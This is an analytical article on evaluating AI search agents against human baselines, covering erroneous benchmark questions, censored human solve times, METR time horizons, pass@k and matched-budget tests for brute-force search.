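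That question was one of ten in a sample of 200 in which they confirmed errors. The students had already screened the whole set carefully once, so this 5% is the error rate that remained after screening. Given the sample size, the true rate of such detectable errors could be anywhere from about 2% to 9%. The leading agents now miss only 7% to 10% of BrowseComp questions. If the full benchmark has a similar error rate, faulty questions may account for a substantial part of those misses.

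### Answers that don't fit

The July 2025 version of the WebSailor paper prints two sample questions. One asks for a musical piece closely associated with a South American capital. Its lyricist later received a local civic honour, and its composer trained at an arts institution in western Colombia. The printed answer is "the Rue de Rivoli", a street in Paris. This seems not to fit the question at all, since the clues seem to describe a city's anthem.

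This may be a printing mistake, but it matters because Li and colleagues present the two questions as typical of those human researchers couldn't solve within two hours. If the printed answer is the one used for marking, nobody could solve the question however long they had, and a human score of zero on such questions would be evidence of a bad answer key.

Wrong reference answers probably do little harm in WebSailor's training. A model that searches sensibly won't give the Rue de Rivoli as its answer, and the training discards questions where no attempt matches the reference answer. A benchmark has no such safeguard, so every wrong reference answer lowers the scores of agents that get the question right.

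Sometimes the answer is acceptable but a clue is false. Another BrowseComp-Plus question describes a 2023 article about allegory in an animated film and says that its author once received the Henry Adams Medal, an architecture prize. Zhao and colleagues found that the author and the medallist are different people with the same name. An agent that ignores the medal can still answer correctly, while a more careful agent that insists on confirming every clue may reject the reference answer.

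Human-written questions may also be less consistent as training material. When Li and colleagues trained a model on the BrowseComp questions, it did much worse than a model trained on their synthetic questions. They suggest that the human-written data is "inherently noisier", but they also point out that there is little of it, which could explain the result even if the questions contain no errors.

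### Hard only because it is obscure

A question can have a unique and correct answer and still reveal nothing about strategy. Lee and colleagues had an AI agent write 100 more questions for K-BrowseComp. One asks for the file size shown next to a PDF in a polar research institute's online repository. The answer is 698.85 kB. A model found the right part of the repository but failed because of a clerical error, copying the size of a neighbouring file, 1.56 MB.

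The agent's selection process encourages this. From 268 draft questions, the agent kept those that met three conditions: the answer didn't appear directly in search results, a model could extract it when given the source page, and two other models failed to find it by searching. The second condition ensures that one page contains the answer, so solving the question often means finding that page and reading it carefully.

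Selecting questions that models fail doesn't make them harder for people. In samples of 30, people solved one of the handwritten questions and eight of the machine-made ones, while GPT-5.5 solved 15 of the handwritten and 11 of the machine-made. The machine-made questions were therefore harder for GPT-5.5 but easier for people, though the samples are small.

One way to detect obscurity is to give an agent a better search tool and see how many more questions it answers. Chen and colleagues did this with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions with a traditional keyword search and 70.1% with a newer method that matches by meaning, while making slightly fewer searches. A good part of the difficulty was therefore in finding the right page. But most questions probably also require some combining of evidence, because each has an average of 6.1 supporting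 documents, and fewer than half of those contain the answer.

*LiveBrowseComp* uses obscure facts to keep models from answering from memory. Every question must also require several steps and several sources, so an obscure fact is never enough by itself.

### Testing for a second answer

Working backwards lets a question writer quickly confirm that an answer fits, but ruling out every other answer still takes a long time. In the botanist example, confirming the answer takes 12 minutes and ruling out the others takes 101 hours, twice what an average solver would need. Nobody spends that long on each of a thousand questions, so benchmark builders do a partial search for other answers and keep the question if they find none.

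The method that takes the least extra work uses model runs that the researchers need anyway. For the handwritten part of K-BrowseComp, Lee and colleagues inspected every case in which a test model gave a definite answer that differed from the reference. Zhou and colleagues did this more systematically, collecting answers from at least five AI systems and having annotators check them against the clues. LiveBrowseComp uses more human labour. Verifiers retrace the writer's evidence page by page and check a pool of rival answers generated by several models. Three verifiers assess each question without knowing who the others are, and a fourth cross-checks the results.

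Zhao and colleagues automated most of the checking. A model keeps proposing answers even after one has passed, then for every answer it labels each clue as supported, contradicted or not found. People need to review only the questions where two different answers pass on every clue. The team's own review agreed with about 96% of the model's labels.

| Test | Used by | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect rival answers from ordinary test runs | Lee and colleagues | researchers' time, since the runs already exist |
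| Collect answers from several systems and check them by hand | Zhou and colleagues | about 2,000 runs for 404 questions, plus the checking |
| Retrace the evidence and check a pool of rivals | *LiveBrowseComp* | four people per question, plus the model runs |
| Repeat attempts and let a model check each clue | Zhao and colleagues | model and search fees, plus review of flagged questions |
| Go through every candidate | nobody at scale | about 101 hours for the botanist question |

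All of these except the last can miss a second valid answer. If that answer has a chance r of turning up in any one run, then n independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − r)^n. If it turns up in one run in ten, five runs all miss it 59% of the time and thirty runs all miss it 4% of the time. Systems that share the same search engine and similar training data will miss it more often, because they tend to overlook the same things.

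This weakness is a particular problem for claims of superhuman search. The rival answers left in a benchmark are those that its writers and the models of the time didn't find. A later agent that searches more widely is more likely to find one, and the marker will then count its answer as wrong. The repair is simple once someone notices. For the esports question, Zhao and colleagues changed the answer key to accept any of the three teams.

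## Measuring people on tasks that most of them fail

If a person searches for an answer for two hours and stops without finding it, the attempt shows only that they needed more than two hours. They might have found the answer ten minutes later, or never. An attempt like this, which ends before the person succeeds, is called censored.

Leaving out failed searches would make people look faster than they are. Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. Leaving those patients out would make the disease look deadlier than it is, so researchers include their survival times so far as lower limits. When annotators tried BrowseComp questions for *LiveBrowseComp*, 70% of attempts failed, so that human baseline depends heavily on how evaluators treat failures.

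### One result, two explanations

Suppose evaluators collect 100 attempts with a time cap of two hours per attempt, and 30 succeed. How many would have succeeded with a cap of eight hours?

One possibility is that the chance of success in the next hour is always the same, however long the person has already worked. Since 70% of attempts remain unsolved after two hours, 70% of those will remain unsolved after another two, and so on. The share solved after t hours is

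F(t) = 1 − 0.7^(t/2).

This reaches one half at about 3.9 hours, which is the median solve time, and 76% at eight hours.

Another possibility is that only 35% of the questions are within these people's reach. The rest might need a language they can't read, or have a wrong reference answer. If the chance per hour is constant for the questions within reach, the result at two hours fits

F(t) = 0.35 × (1 − (1/7)^(t/2)),

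which never passes 35%.

| Time allowed | Solved if the hourly chance is constant | Solved if 35% of questions are within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 16% | 22% |
| 2 hours | 30% | 30% |
| 4 hours | 51% | 34% |
| 8 hours | 76% | 35% |
| 24 hours | 99% | 35% |

The 30 successes are fully consistent with both explanations. The first is that these people are slow but would solve nearly all the questions in a few days. The second is that no amount of time would help them with most of the questions, which is much closer to what "superhuman" suggests.

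The times at which people succeeded provide some evidence, since the first explanation predicts about 16 solutions in the first hour and the second about 22. But a set that mixes fairly easy questions with very slow ones would also produce many early solutions, and its total would eventually pass 35%. A longer trial is therefore needed to distinguish the explanations. If the 70 unsuccessful people worked for another two hours, the first explanation predicts 21 more solutions and the second only about four. This would take at most 140 hours of work and cost up to roughly $1,340 at the $9.60 an hour that the annotators for *LiveBrowseComp* earned. It would still provide little evidence about what people could do in a week.

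In this example, reporting solve times for only the people who succeed would also be misleading. If the hourly chance of success is constant, the median time among those 30 people is about 55 minutes, less than a quarter of the true median of 3.9 hours.

### Attempts that stop at different times

With a fixed cap, every failed attempt lasts equally long. In many trials, people stop at different times, and a simple success rate then treats someone who left early as equivalent to someone who worked to the end. The standard correction is the Kaplan–Meier estimate. Whenever somebody succeeds, the analyst multiplies the share still unsolved by the proportion of running attempts that did not succeed at that moment:

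S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over all solve times up to t,

where nᵢ is the number of attempts still running and dᵢ the number that succeed. Here is an invented case with ten attempts.

| Minute | Event | Attempts running just before | Estimated share unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | one person succeeds | 10 | 90% |
| 90 | one person succeeds | 9 | 80% |
| 120 | four people give up | 8 | 80% |
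| 150 | one person succeeds | 4 | 60% |
| 180 | the cap stops the last three | 3 | 60% |

Three people in ten succeeded, but the method estimates that 40% would have done so within three hours if nobody had given up early. This assumes that the four who left had the same prospects as the four who carried on. People usually give up because they are stuck, so 40% is probably too high. Without the assumption, the figure could be anywhere from 30%, if none of the four who left would have succeeded, to 70%, if all of them would have. A fixed time cap avoids the problem because everyone stops after the same amount of time, however well their search is going.

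### Two claims about two hours

*LiveBrowseComp* ran a human trial with annotators who had not written any of the questions. They solved 30% of BrowseComp and 31% of the new set. The trial had no time limit, but annotators could not give up on a question before two hours.

The minimum prevents people from quitting after ten minutes, so each failure is fairly strong evidence. But the 30% success rate includes people who found the answer in the third hour, so the formulas above can't simply be applied to it, and the rate at two hours may be lower. People also chose when to stop, which makes the Kaplan–Meier estimate unreliable beyond the second hour. The paper does plot the times of solved and unsolved attempts separately, as it should, and describes the patterns for the two benchmarks as closely matched.

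The text gives neither the number of people nor the number of attempts, so readers can't tell how precise the 30% is. If it came from 100 independent attempts, the 95% confidence interval would be about 22% to 40%. With 30 attempts, it would be about 17% to 48%. If some people made several attempts, those attempts would not be independent, and both intervals would be wider.

Because people scored 30% on one benchmark and 31% on the other, the paper argues that the new questions are no harder than the old ones and that agents do worse on them for other reasons. With 100 attempts on each benchmark, the true human scores could differ by as much as 14 points. Ten of the eleven agents lost at least 23 points, so the argument would still hold for them. DeepSeek v3.2 lost only about 14, so a difference in difficulty could explain its whole drop.

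The choice of people may have affected the score too. Annotators had to solve at least two of ten BrowseComp questions under the same two-hour rule before they could write questions for LiveBrowseComp. Someone who can solve 30% of such questions has an 85% chance of passing this test, and someone who can solve 10% has a 26% chance. The paper doesn't make clear whether the people in the later trial had to pass it. If they did, 30% overstates what unscreened annotators would achieve.

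Li and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion, calling WebSailor's training questions "intractable for human researchers" within a two-hour limit. They report no numbers, and even if every attempt failed, the strength of the evidence would depend on how many attempts there were. Ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%, not far below the 30% for BrowseComp. Thirty failures in thirty would lower that upper bound to about 10%. All of these attempts would also be censored at two hours, so they could show that a question takes longer than that but not that it is intractable.

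A reporting standard would have exposed these gaps. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) lists what developers should report about a human baseline when they test models' knowledge of chemistry and biology. Its items apply equally well to tests of search.

| What to report | LiveBrowseComp's human trial | WebSailor's claim about people |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | not given | not given |
| Qualifications | not given separately for this group | "human researchers" |
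| Recruitment | through an annotation company | not given |
| Results | 30% and 31%, with a plot of times | no figures |
| Conditions and resources | web search only, at least two hours before giving up | two hours, as an example |
| Differences from the AI test | agents could also run code, and had up to 250 steps | not given |

Under the standard, developers without a human baseline should also explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and offer another point of comparison. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports with the standard and found that many details were reported inconsistently and a few appeared in none of the reports.

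### Questions that people have already failed

The ten-minute check that Allabadi and colleagues describe for BrowseComp and the 30-minute check for LiveBrowseComp both remove questions that people are good at. This can make agents appear to have an advantage over people when they have none.

Take an invented pool of questions in which people solve 80% of the first half and 20% of the second, while an agent solves 20% of the first half and 80% of the second. Each scores 50% overall. Now let one person try every question, and discard those they solve. One fifth of the first half survives and four fifths of the second. On the remaining questions, a new group of people scores

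0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 20% = 32%,

and the agent scores 68%. Neither has become better or worse at searching. The person who did the screening scores zero on the same set, which is why a human baseline has to come from new people, as LiveBrowseComp's did.

Screening questions against AI systems as well as people, as BrowseComp did, can offset this effect. But those systems are now obsolete, while people are much the same, so the AI screen has probably weakened more than the human one. LiveBrowseComp checked difficulty only against people. If its selection biases the comparison, it favours agents, and people may do better on unselected questions of this kind than 31% suggests.

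Selecting tasks can also raise the human success rate. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues wrote 71 very short tasks, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password. They dropped any task that more than one person had failed, which left 66. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at these tasks, or 95%, partly because the tasks they found hard had been removed.

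### Pay, fatigue and missing background

A person may fail a question they could have solved because they are tired, bored or better paid for doing something else. Kwa and colleagues discuss this problem. Most of them work at METR, which measures how well AI agents carry out long tasks on their own. For its longer software tasks, METR hired professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and paid bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. The bonuses encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early so they could move on to tasks where they expected to earn more.

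METR's main measure for models is the 50% time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It comes from fitting the curve

p = σ(β · (log h − log t)),

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time people need for the task, h is the horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero, so p is 50% when t equals h.

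Kwa and colleagues paid people for up to eight hours per task, but when they fitted the same curve to the human attempts, the human horizon was only about 90 minutes. Taken literally, this puts the professionals below o3, which has a horizon of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues think the human figure is artificially low because so many failures seemed to result from the pay scheme.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that human success rates, though imperfect, are a better standard than a fixed 50%, since people also fail more often as tasks get longer. A model's horizon would then be the task length at which its success rate drops below the human rate. But this makes the horizon very sensitive to how hard people tried. According to a comment under *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, if well-motivated people did about twice as well as METR's participants on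 the longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 would have a horizon of only 35.9 minutes. The estimated date at which models reach human level would move much less, from early to late 2026.

Background knowledge can matter even more than effort. When METR asked outside contractors to fix problems in its own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One repair took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes, while a contractor spent 113 minutes and produced a solution that still needed changes. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than one would expect from the maintainers' times. Whether an agent looks superhuman can therefore depend on how well the people it is compared with know the material.

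Background knowledge probably matters for search questions too. One LiveBrowseComp question describes a software vulnerability and asks for the year of another, which affects an email marketing tool and has a severity score 0.7 points higher. A security specialist would know which public database to open and how the scores work, but an annotator without that background might spend most of the two hours learning what the question means. METR's researchers watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that people spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, even though the designers had tried to write tasks that needed little background.

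### When more time changes the ranking

Whether people or agents score higher can depend on the time allowed. Suppose people solve 30% of BrowseComp questions after exactly two hours. If their hourly chance of success is constant, they pass Deep Research's published score of 51.5% after about four hours and Claude Opus 5's 90.8% after about thirteen. If they can solve only 35% of the questions however long they work, they never reach either score. Agents could also improve with more time, so a full comparison needs success rates over time for both people and agents.

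RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks from 2024, is well suited to drawing such curves. One task is to make a training program run faster without changing its behaviour. Another is to repair a language model after someone has scrambled part of it. Solutions are scored on a scale instead of being marked right or wrong. People had eight hours to get the best score they could, so even those who did poorly produced a measurable result. If evaluators record the best score so far at regular intervals, they can see who is ahead after one hour, four hours or eight. Participants could use AI tools, though, so their scores may be higher than they would have been without help.

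Kwa and colleagues later included RE-Bench in their time-horizon measure, which required converting its scores to pass or fail. They set the pass mark at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. Many of those experts would probably fail by this standard, since roughly half of any group tends to score below its average. The conversion also hides any change in ranking, because an agent that is ahead of people after one hour but behind them after eight counts only as a fail.

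Models have improved a great deal since. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a range from 170 to 729, and that of o3 at 121 minutes. It noted that relatively few of METR's tasks were too hard for the latest models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a horizon expresses the difficulty of tasks in terms of how long they take people, not how long the agent worked, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A horizon of 320 minutes therefore can't show whether an agent or a person would do better if both had 320 minutes.

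### Long tasks without measured times

As agents improve, evaluators need longer tasks, and it becomes harder to measure how people perform on them. METR's January update increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but the number of these with measured human times fell from six to five. The other 26 have estimated times.

One likely reason is the time required. Kwa and colleagues found that often fewer than half of attempts at the longest tasks succeeded. If 40% succeed and every attempt takes eight hours, three successes on each of the 26 tasks would require about 195 attempts and 1,560 hours of skilled work. The human attempts in the original study took 2,529 hours in total.

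Even the measured times are uncertain, because METR uses only successful attempts. It takes the geometric mean of their times, which gives very slow people less weight than an ordinary average does. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out failures makes tasks look shorter than they are, especially the long ones. This understates the models' abilities, because a model that completes a ten-hour task gets credit for a shorter one.

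For tasks without a successful timed attempt, Kwa and colleagues estimated the time from the length of informal test runs and the times for similar tasks. *Think Fast* (2026), which uses some of the same tasks to measure how well models do without written reasoning, describes these figures as forecasts by the task's creator. METR publishes no error range for the times, so *Think Fast* assumes that the true value lies between 0.7 and 1.5 times the published one, or 7 to 15 hours for a ten-hour task. This seems optimistic, because contractors and maintainers can differ by a factor of five or more on the same task.

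Estimated times are good enough to rank tasks roughly by length. They can also support a trend. If every estimate were half the true time, every model's horizon would be half its true value, but the doubling time would stay the same. Errors that vary with task length, however, can distort the trend. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with estimated times, Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024. They suspect that the estimates were too low for the easiest problems, which would make progress look faster than it was.

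A task that takes people a long time may also be easier or harder for a model than that time suggests. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) considers letting a task's difficulty for models differ from the time it takes people. It concludes that the effect is unclear but relatively unlikely to move the results outside their existing ranges, which are wide, as the one for Claude Opus 4.5 shows.

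An estimated time can't replace a human success rate, because an estimate of ten hours is only the time a capable person would need if they finished, not a measure of how many would finish. Evaluators can at least establish that the task is possible. Kwa and colleagues had people complete every task in their original set at least once, sometimes in informal runs excluded from the human data. Li and colleagues report no such check for WebSailor's questions, so when a person fails, the question might be hard or might have no findable answer.

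The five long tasks with measured times are also an unreliable guide to the other 26, because they are probably the ones that people found easier. METR uses a measured time when at least one timed attempt succeeded and an estimate when none did. To check the estimates properly, METR could choose a few of the 26 at random and pay people to keep working well past the estimated time.

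## Testing whether an agent's success is brute force

An agent that scores higher than people may simply have tried far more options than they did. Brute force is one end of a scale. At the other end is strategic search, in which each result changes what the agent tries next, so it never tries most of the options. Real systems fall somewhere between them. The simplest measure of where a system falls is how much it tries for each success:

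effort per success = average effort per question / share of questions solved.

Tool calls on failed questions count towards the effort, because nobody knows in advance which searches will work. An agent that makes 80 tool calls per question and solves 40% of the questions makes 200 calls per success.

This number is hard to interpret without a comparison. In the botanist example, a solver working only from a list of 2,000 people would check about 1,000 of them before finding the right one. An agent that found him after 50 look-ups would have needed a twentieth as many. If the list had only 60 people, 50 look-ups would be close to brute force. For WebSailor, the only comparison of this kind is Li and colleagues' rough estimate that a naive search would take thousands of tool calls.

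### Positions per move in chess

Chess programs illustrate the scale because their designers report how many positions they examine. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined between 100 and 200 million positions a second. DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, examined about 60,000 a second, yet it beat Stockfish, a conventional program that examined about 60 million. Psychologists have asked strong human players to think aloud, and a rough estimate from these studies is that players examine a hundred positions or fewer for a difficult move.

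| Player | Positions examined in a three-minute move |
|---|---|
| Deep Blue | 18 to 36 billion |
| AlphaZero | about 11 million |
| Strong human player | perhaps 100 |

AlphaZero used a neural network to judge which moves were worth examining, so it could ignore most of the positions that Deep Blue would have examined. It still examined about 100,000 times as many positions per move as a person does, so it was much closer to brute force than a person is. Deep Blue wasn't purely brute force either, since it skipped lines of play it could prove were worse than ones it had already found.

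The count per move also leaves out training. AlphaZero learned its judgement from tens of millions of games against itself, far more than any person could play in a lifetime. A system can therefore look strategic in use because it did its trial and error during training.

### Many attempts and one answer

The easiest form of brute force for a language-model agent is to run it again. If the agent has a chance p of answering a question correctly, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct is

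pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

An agent that is right 5% of the time on every question therefore has a pass@64 of 1 − 0.95^64, or 96%. Its developer could report either figure for the same agent.

As with groups of people, the result depends on all questions being equally hard. An agent that solves the same 5% of questions every time and never solves the others also has a pass@1 of 5%, but its pass@64 is still 5%. Evaluators therefore need to run several attempts at each question.

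To estimate pass@k, they usually run n attempts, where n is at least k, and count the number c that are correct. The standard estimator, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2021 for programs that write code, is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct attempt. With ten attempts, two of them correct, the estimate for k = 3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Putting the observed rate of 20% into the first formula gives 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. That shortcut is too low on average, because the curve flattens as p rises, so overestimates of p add less than underestimates take away. Averaging the estimator over all questions gives the score for the benchmark.

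A high pass@k is useful only if there is a way to pick out the right answer. With 64 attempts, the 5% agent produces about three right answers and 61 wrong ones. If the task is to write a program that passes a set of tests, running the tests identifies the right ones. There is no such test for a question like which computer a software developer bought in the 1980s.

Majority voting returns the answer that appears most often. It can work even when only 5% of attempts are correct, provided the wrong answers are all different, because in 64 attempts about three correct answers would then outvote wrong answers that each appear once. But if one wrong answer turns up 10% of the time, it will get about six votes to the correct answer's three. Extra attempts make this worse, because the agent's most likely answer then wins more reliably.

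Best-of-n selection scores every answer and returns the highest-scoring one. The score may be the agent's own confidence or another model's judgement. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of right answers and only 10% of wrong ones. It would accept about three right answers and six wrong ones from the 5% agent's 64, so a random choice among them would be right only about a third of the time. The checker would have to reject more than 95% of wrong answers for most of the answers it accepts to be right.

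Selecting an answer from several attempts can even do worse than making a single attempt. *Seer* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) tested both methods on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. With the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one attempt scored 57.3%, a vote among four attempts scored 53.4%, and having a model judge the four scored 47.6%. Some of the drop may be chance, but neither method produced the improvement that a pass@4 score would suggest.

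### Matched budgets and the choice of unit

A matched-budget test allows two methods the same amount of a specified resource. The natural baseline for detecting brute force is the same model making repeated attempts, with a selection rule that has no access to the correct answer. If a search method beats this baseline on the same budget, the number of attempts can't explain its lead. But the result can depend on which resource is matched.

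*Search More, Think Less* (2026), by a team at the phone maker OPPO, introduces an agent called SMTL, which divides a question into subtasks and pursues several at once, so one step can include several tool calls. The first four columns below come from the paper, and the last two are calculated from them.

| Agent on BrowseComp | Accuracy | Steps per question | Calls per step | Calls per question | Calls per correct answer |
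|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 43.4% | 75.2 | 1.0 | 75 | 173 |
| SMTL, at most 100 steps | 44.6% | 60.4 | 3.5 | 211 | 474 |
| MiroThinker v1.0 | 41.2% | 206.0 | 1.0 | 206 | 500 |
| SMTL, at most 300 steps | 48.6% | 150.7 | 3.7 | 558 | 1,147 |

SMTL-100 takes about 20% fewer steps than Tongyi DeepResearch but makes nearly three times as many tool calls. Their accuracy is about the same, especially if SMTL-100's score is 43.6%, as in the paper's main results table, rather than 44.6%. The abstract also reports that SMTL-100 takes 70.7% fewer steps than MiroThinker, but those two agents make nearly the same number of tool calls.

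Steps are a reasonable unit for measuring waiting time, because calls made together return at about the same time. The paper reports up to 2.6 times less delay. Calls are a better unit for testing brute force, because each one is something the agent tried. But the amount of searching per call can vary. When the researchers raised the number of results per search from four to eight, the accuracy of SMTL-300 rose from 43.8% to 47.0%. Token counts include the model's work but not the search engine's. Monetary cost covers both, but prices keep changing. A careful comparison therefore reports several units.

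In the two SMTL rows, raising the limit from 100 to 300 steps adds about 346 calls per question and raises accuracy by four or five points, so each additional correct answer takes roughly 7,000 to 8,700 extra calls. Most successful attempts finish well before the limit, while failed ones tend to reach it. The paper attributes the gain to extra chances to correct a poor direction. That may be right, but the number of calls needed for those last few points is much closer to brute force than the average suggests.

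### Three attempts to search with less

In *Explore Before Committing*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared their method, HypoSearch, with repeated attempts by the same model. When several directions look plausible, HypoSearch writes up to five hypotheses and runs a short, separate search for each. It then compares the evidence and either answers or writes new hypotheses. This is meant to avoid spending a whole attempt on a bad first guess. According to the paper, about 78% of failed attempts on BrowseComp went wrong while the agent was still choosing a direction.

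With Kimi K2.5, HypoSearch made an average of 132.5 tool calls per question, compared with about 205 for a majority vote among five full attempts. On a small subset of BrowseComp, HypoSearch scored 66.7%, the vote 65.0% and a single attempt 58.3%. These scores are consistent with a subset of 60 questions, which would mean HypoSearch solved one more question than the vote. On the 289 questions of BrowseComp-ZH, HypoSearch scored 71.6% and the vote 70.6%, a difference of about three questions.

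Those leads are too small to establish better accuracy, although HypoSearch was also slightly ahead on both sets with two other models. The stronger result is that it reached similar accuracy with about a third fewer calls, which is what guidance should achieve and is hard to explain by more tries. The call count excludes the model's work in writing hypotheses and comparing evidence, so a comparison by tokens might be less favourable.

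In *PrimeSeeker*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested three agents on two editions of xbench-DeepSearch, with a shared budget of 300 tool calls per question and up to five retries. On the newer edition, their agent PrimeSeeker solved 68% of questions within the budget and MiroThinker solved 58%. PrimeSeeker used fewer than half as many calls, 68.6 against 144.2.

But the test stopped as soon as an answer matched the reference answer, so the solve rate is a form of pass@k. A real user has no reference answer and wouldn't know when to stop. On a single attempt, MiroThinker scored 57.2% and PrimeSeeker 41.0%, so someone who asked once would do better with MiroThinker. PrimeSeeker's shorter attempts leave room for more retries, and the test uses the reference answer to pick out a correct one. MiroThinker's single-attempt score comes from its developers' own report, so it may have performed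 worse in the new test.

PrimeSeeker's results on the older edition are better evidence of strategy. The two agents scored almost the same on a single attempt, 76.0% and 77.2%, but PrimeSeeker's successful attempts took an average of 16.3 calls and MiroThinker's took 70.4. Stopping at the reference answer can't explain that difference, because the average excludes earlier failed attempts.

Seer, a method from Yuhao Zhou and colleagues, limits real tool calls by predicting their results. The agent proposes several actions, and a second model predicts what each search or page visit would return. A third model scores the predictions, and the agent carries out only the chosen action. With 32 proposals per decision, Qwen3.5-9B's score on GAIA rose from 22.3% to 50.5%. On 200 BrowseComp questions, it rose from 2.5% to 9.5%. The agent made about as many real calls as it did without Seer.

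Seer looks highly strategic if we count only its tool calls, but it examines up to 32 imagined futures before each real action. Those count as search, just as a chess program's search includes positions that never appear on the board. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't compare Seer with repeated attempts using the same amount of computation, and that their method moves computation to the user's own machine.

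It is also unclear how well Seer's scoring model ranks actions. On GAIA, with a much larger model proposing the actions, the researchers compared the scoring model's choices with those of GPT-5.5, which had seen the right answers. The two models chose the same action 25% of the time from four proposals and 10% from 32. Random choices among distinct proposals would agree 25% and 3% of the time. Some of Seer's improvement may therefore come from considering more options rather than from ranking them well.

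### Does reinforcement learning add new reasoning?

Reinforcement learning raised WebSailor's pass@1 by a much larger proportion than its pass@3. Researchers disagree about whether such training teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it succeed more often on problems it could already solve.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model's existing successes more frequent. They compared trained models with their base models, mostly on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when given one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had enough attempts, often dozens or hundreds. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had narrowed the range of problems the models could solve.

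For example, suppose a base model solves one question 30% of the time and another 1% of the time. Training might raise the first rate to 90% but lower the second to zero, because the model rarely earned a reward for the second question.

| | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 15.5% | 96% |
| Trained model | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much more useful to someone who asks once, but it can no longer solve the second question at all.

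A high pass@k can include lucky guesses. The answer to a maths problem is often a small whole number, and a model with hundreds of attempts may reach it through bad reasoning. Xumeng Wen and colleagues therefore proposed counting an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. They found that trained models kept their advantage under this stricter measure, even with many attempts. However, the measure relies on another model to judge the reasoning, and that model can be wrong.

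Another reply is that the training was too short or too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model for much longer and on a wider variety of tasks. They reported that it solved some problems that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it was given. A finite number of failures can't prove that the base model had no chance of success. But if it fails hundreds of times where the trained model often succeeds, saying that training only made success more frequent explains very little.

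The newest evidence suggests that whether a search agent succeeds by brute force depends partly on what its training rewards. Peng and colleagues started with an agent that had learned from examples and trained two versions of it further. They rewarded one only for correct final answers, and the other also for finding intermediate facts that the question writers had recorded.

| Test | Before: pass@1 / pass@3 | Answers only: pass@1 / pass@3 | Answers and evidence: pass@1 / pass@3 |
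|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, English | 34.3 / 51.5 | 32.8 / 50.5 | 39.2 / 53.0 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 40.8 / 62.0 | 47.5 / 63.5 | 42.3 / 62.0 |
| xbench, older edition | 71.6 / 88.0 | 74.0 / 84.0 | 76.0 / 90.0 |
| xbench, newer edition | 40.3 / 60.0 | 35.8 / 56.0 | 41.0 / 64.0 |
| GAIA | 58.3 / 76.7 | 56.3 / 69.9 | 62.1 / 84.5 |

With rewards for answers only, pass@3 fell on four of the five tests, but pass@1 also fell on three of those four, which means much of the training didn't work. Only the older edition of xbench shows the pattern Yue and colleagues describe, with a higher pass@1 and a lower pass@3. When the agent also earned credit for evidence, pass@1 rose on every test and pass@3 rose on four. Some of the differences are small, such as the gain in pass@3 on English BrowseComp, which is three questions out of 200.

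Three attempts are also far too few to settle the dispute, because the base models in Yue and colleagues' experiments often needed many more to catch up with the models trained by reinforcement learning. Cost is probably one reason search researchers stop at three. At 75 calls per attempt, running 256 attempts at each of 200 questions would take 3.84 million tool calls. Until someone runs such a test, the evidence that reinforcement learning gives search agents new abilities remains suggestive.

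### Scoring the number of actions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, has a score that takes into account how much trial and error the player uses. It consists of turn-based games on a grid, with no instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. According to *Schema* (2026), it has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones that the organisers use for official tests, and 55 private ones for a competition.

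The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains that every action counts, whether the player is exploring or carrying out a plan. As *VISTA* (2026) sets it out, the score for a completed level is

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²),

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the upper-median number for first-time human players who completed the level. A level that the agent doesn't finish scores zero. If people needed 20 actions, an agent that needed 40 gets 25%, and one that needed 200 gets 1%. Pressing buttons at random until something happens is therefore a poor way to score points.

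Each level is weighted by its number, so level two counts twice as much as level one. In a game of five levels, an agent that completes the first three as efficiently as people and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. An agent that finishes all five with twice as many actions as people scores 25%. An efficient partial solution can therefore score higher than a complete but wasteful one.

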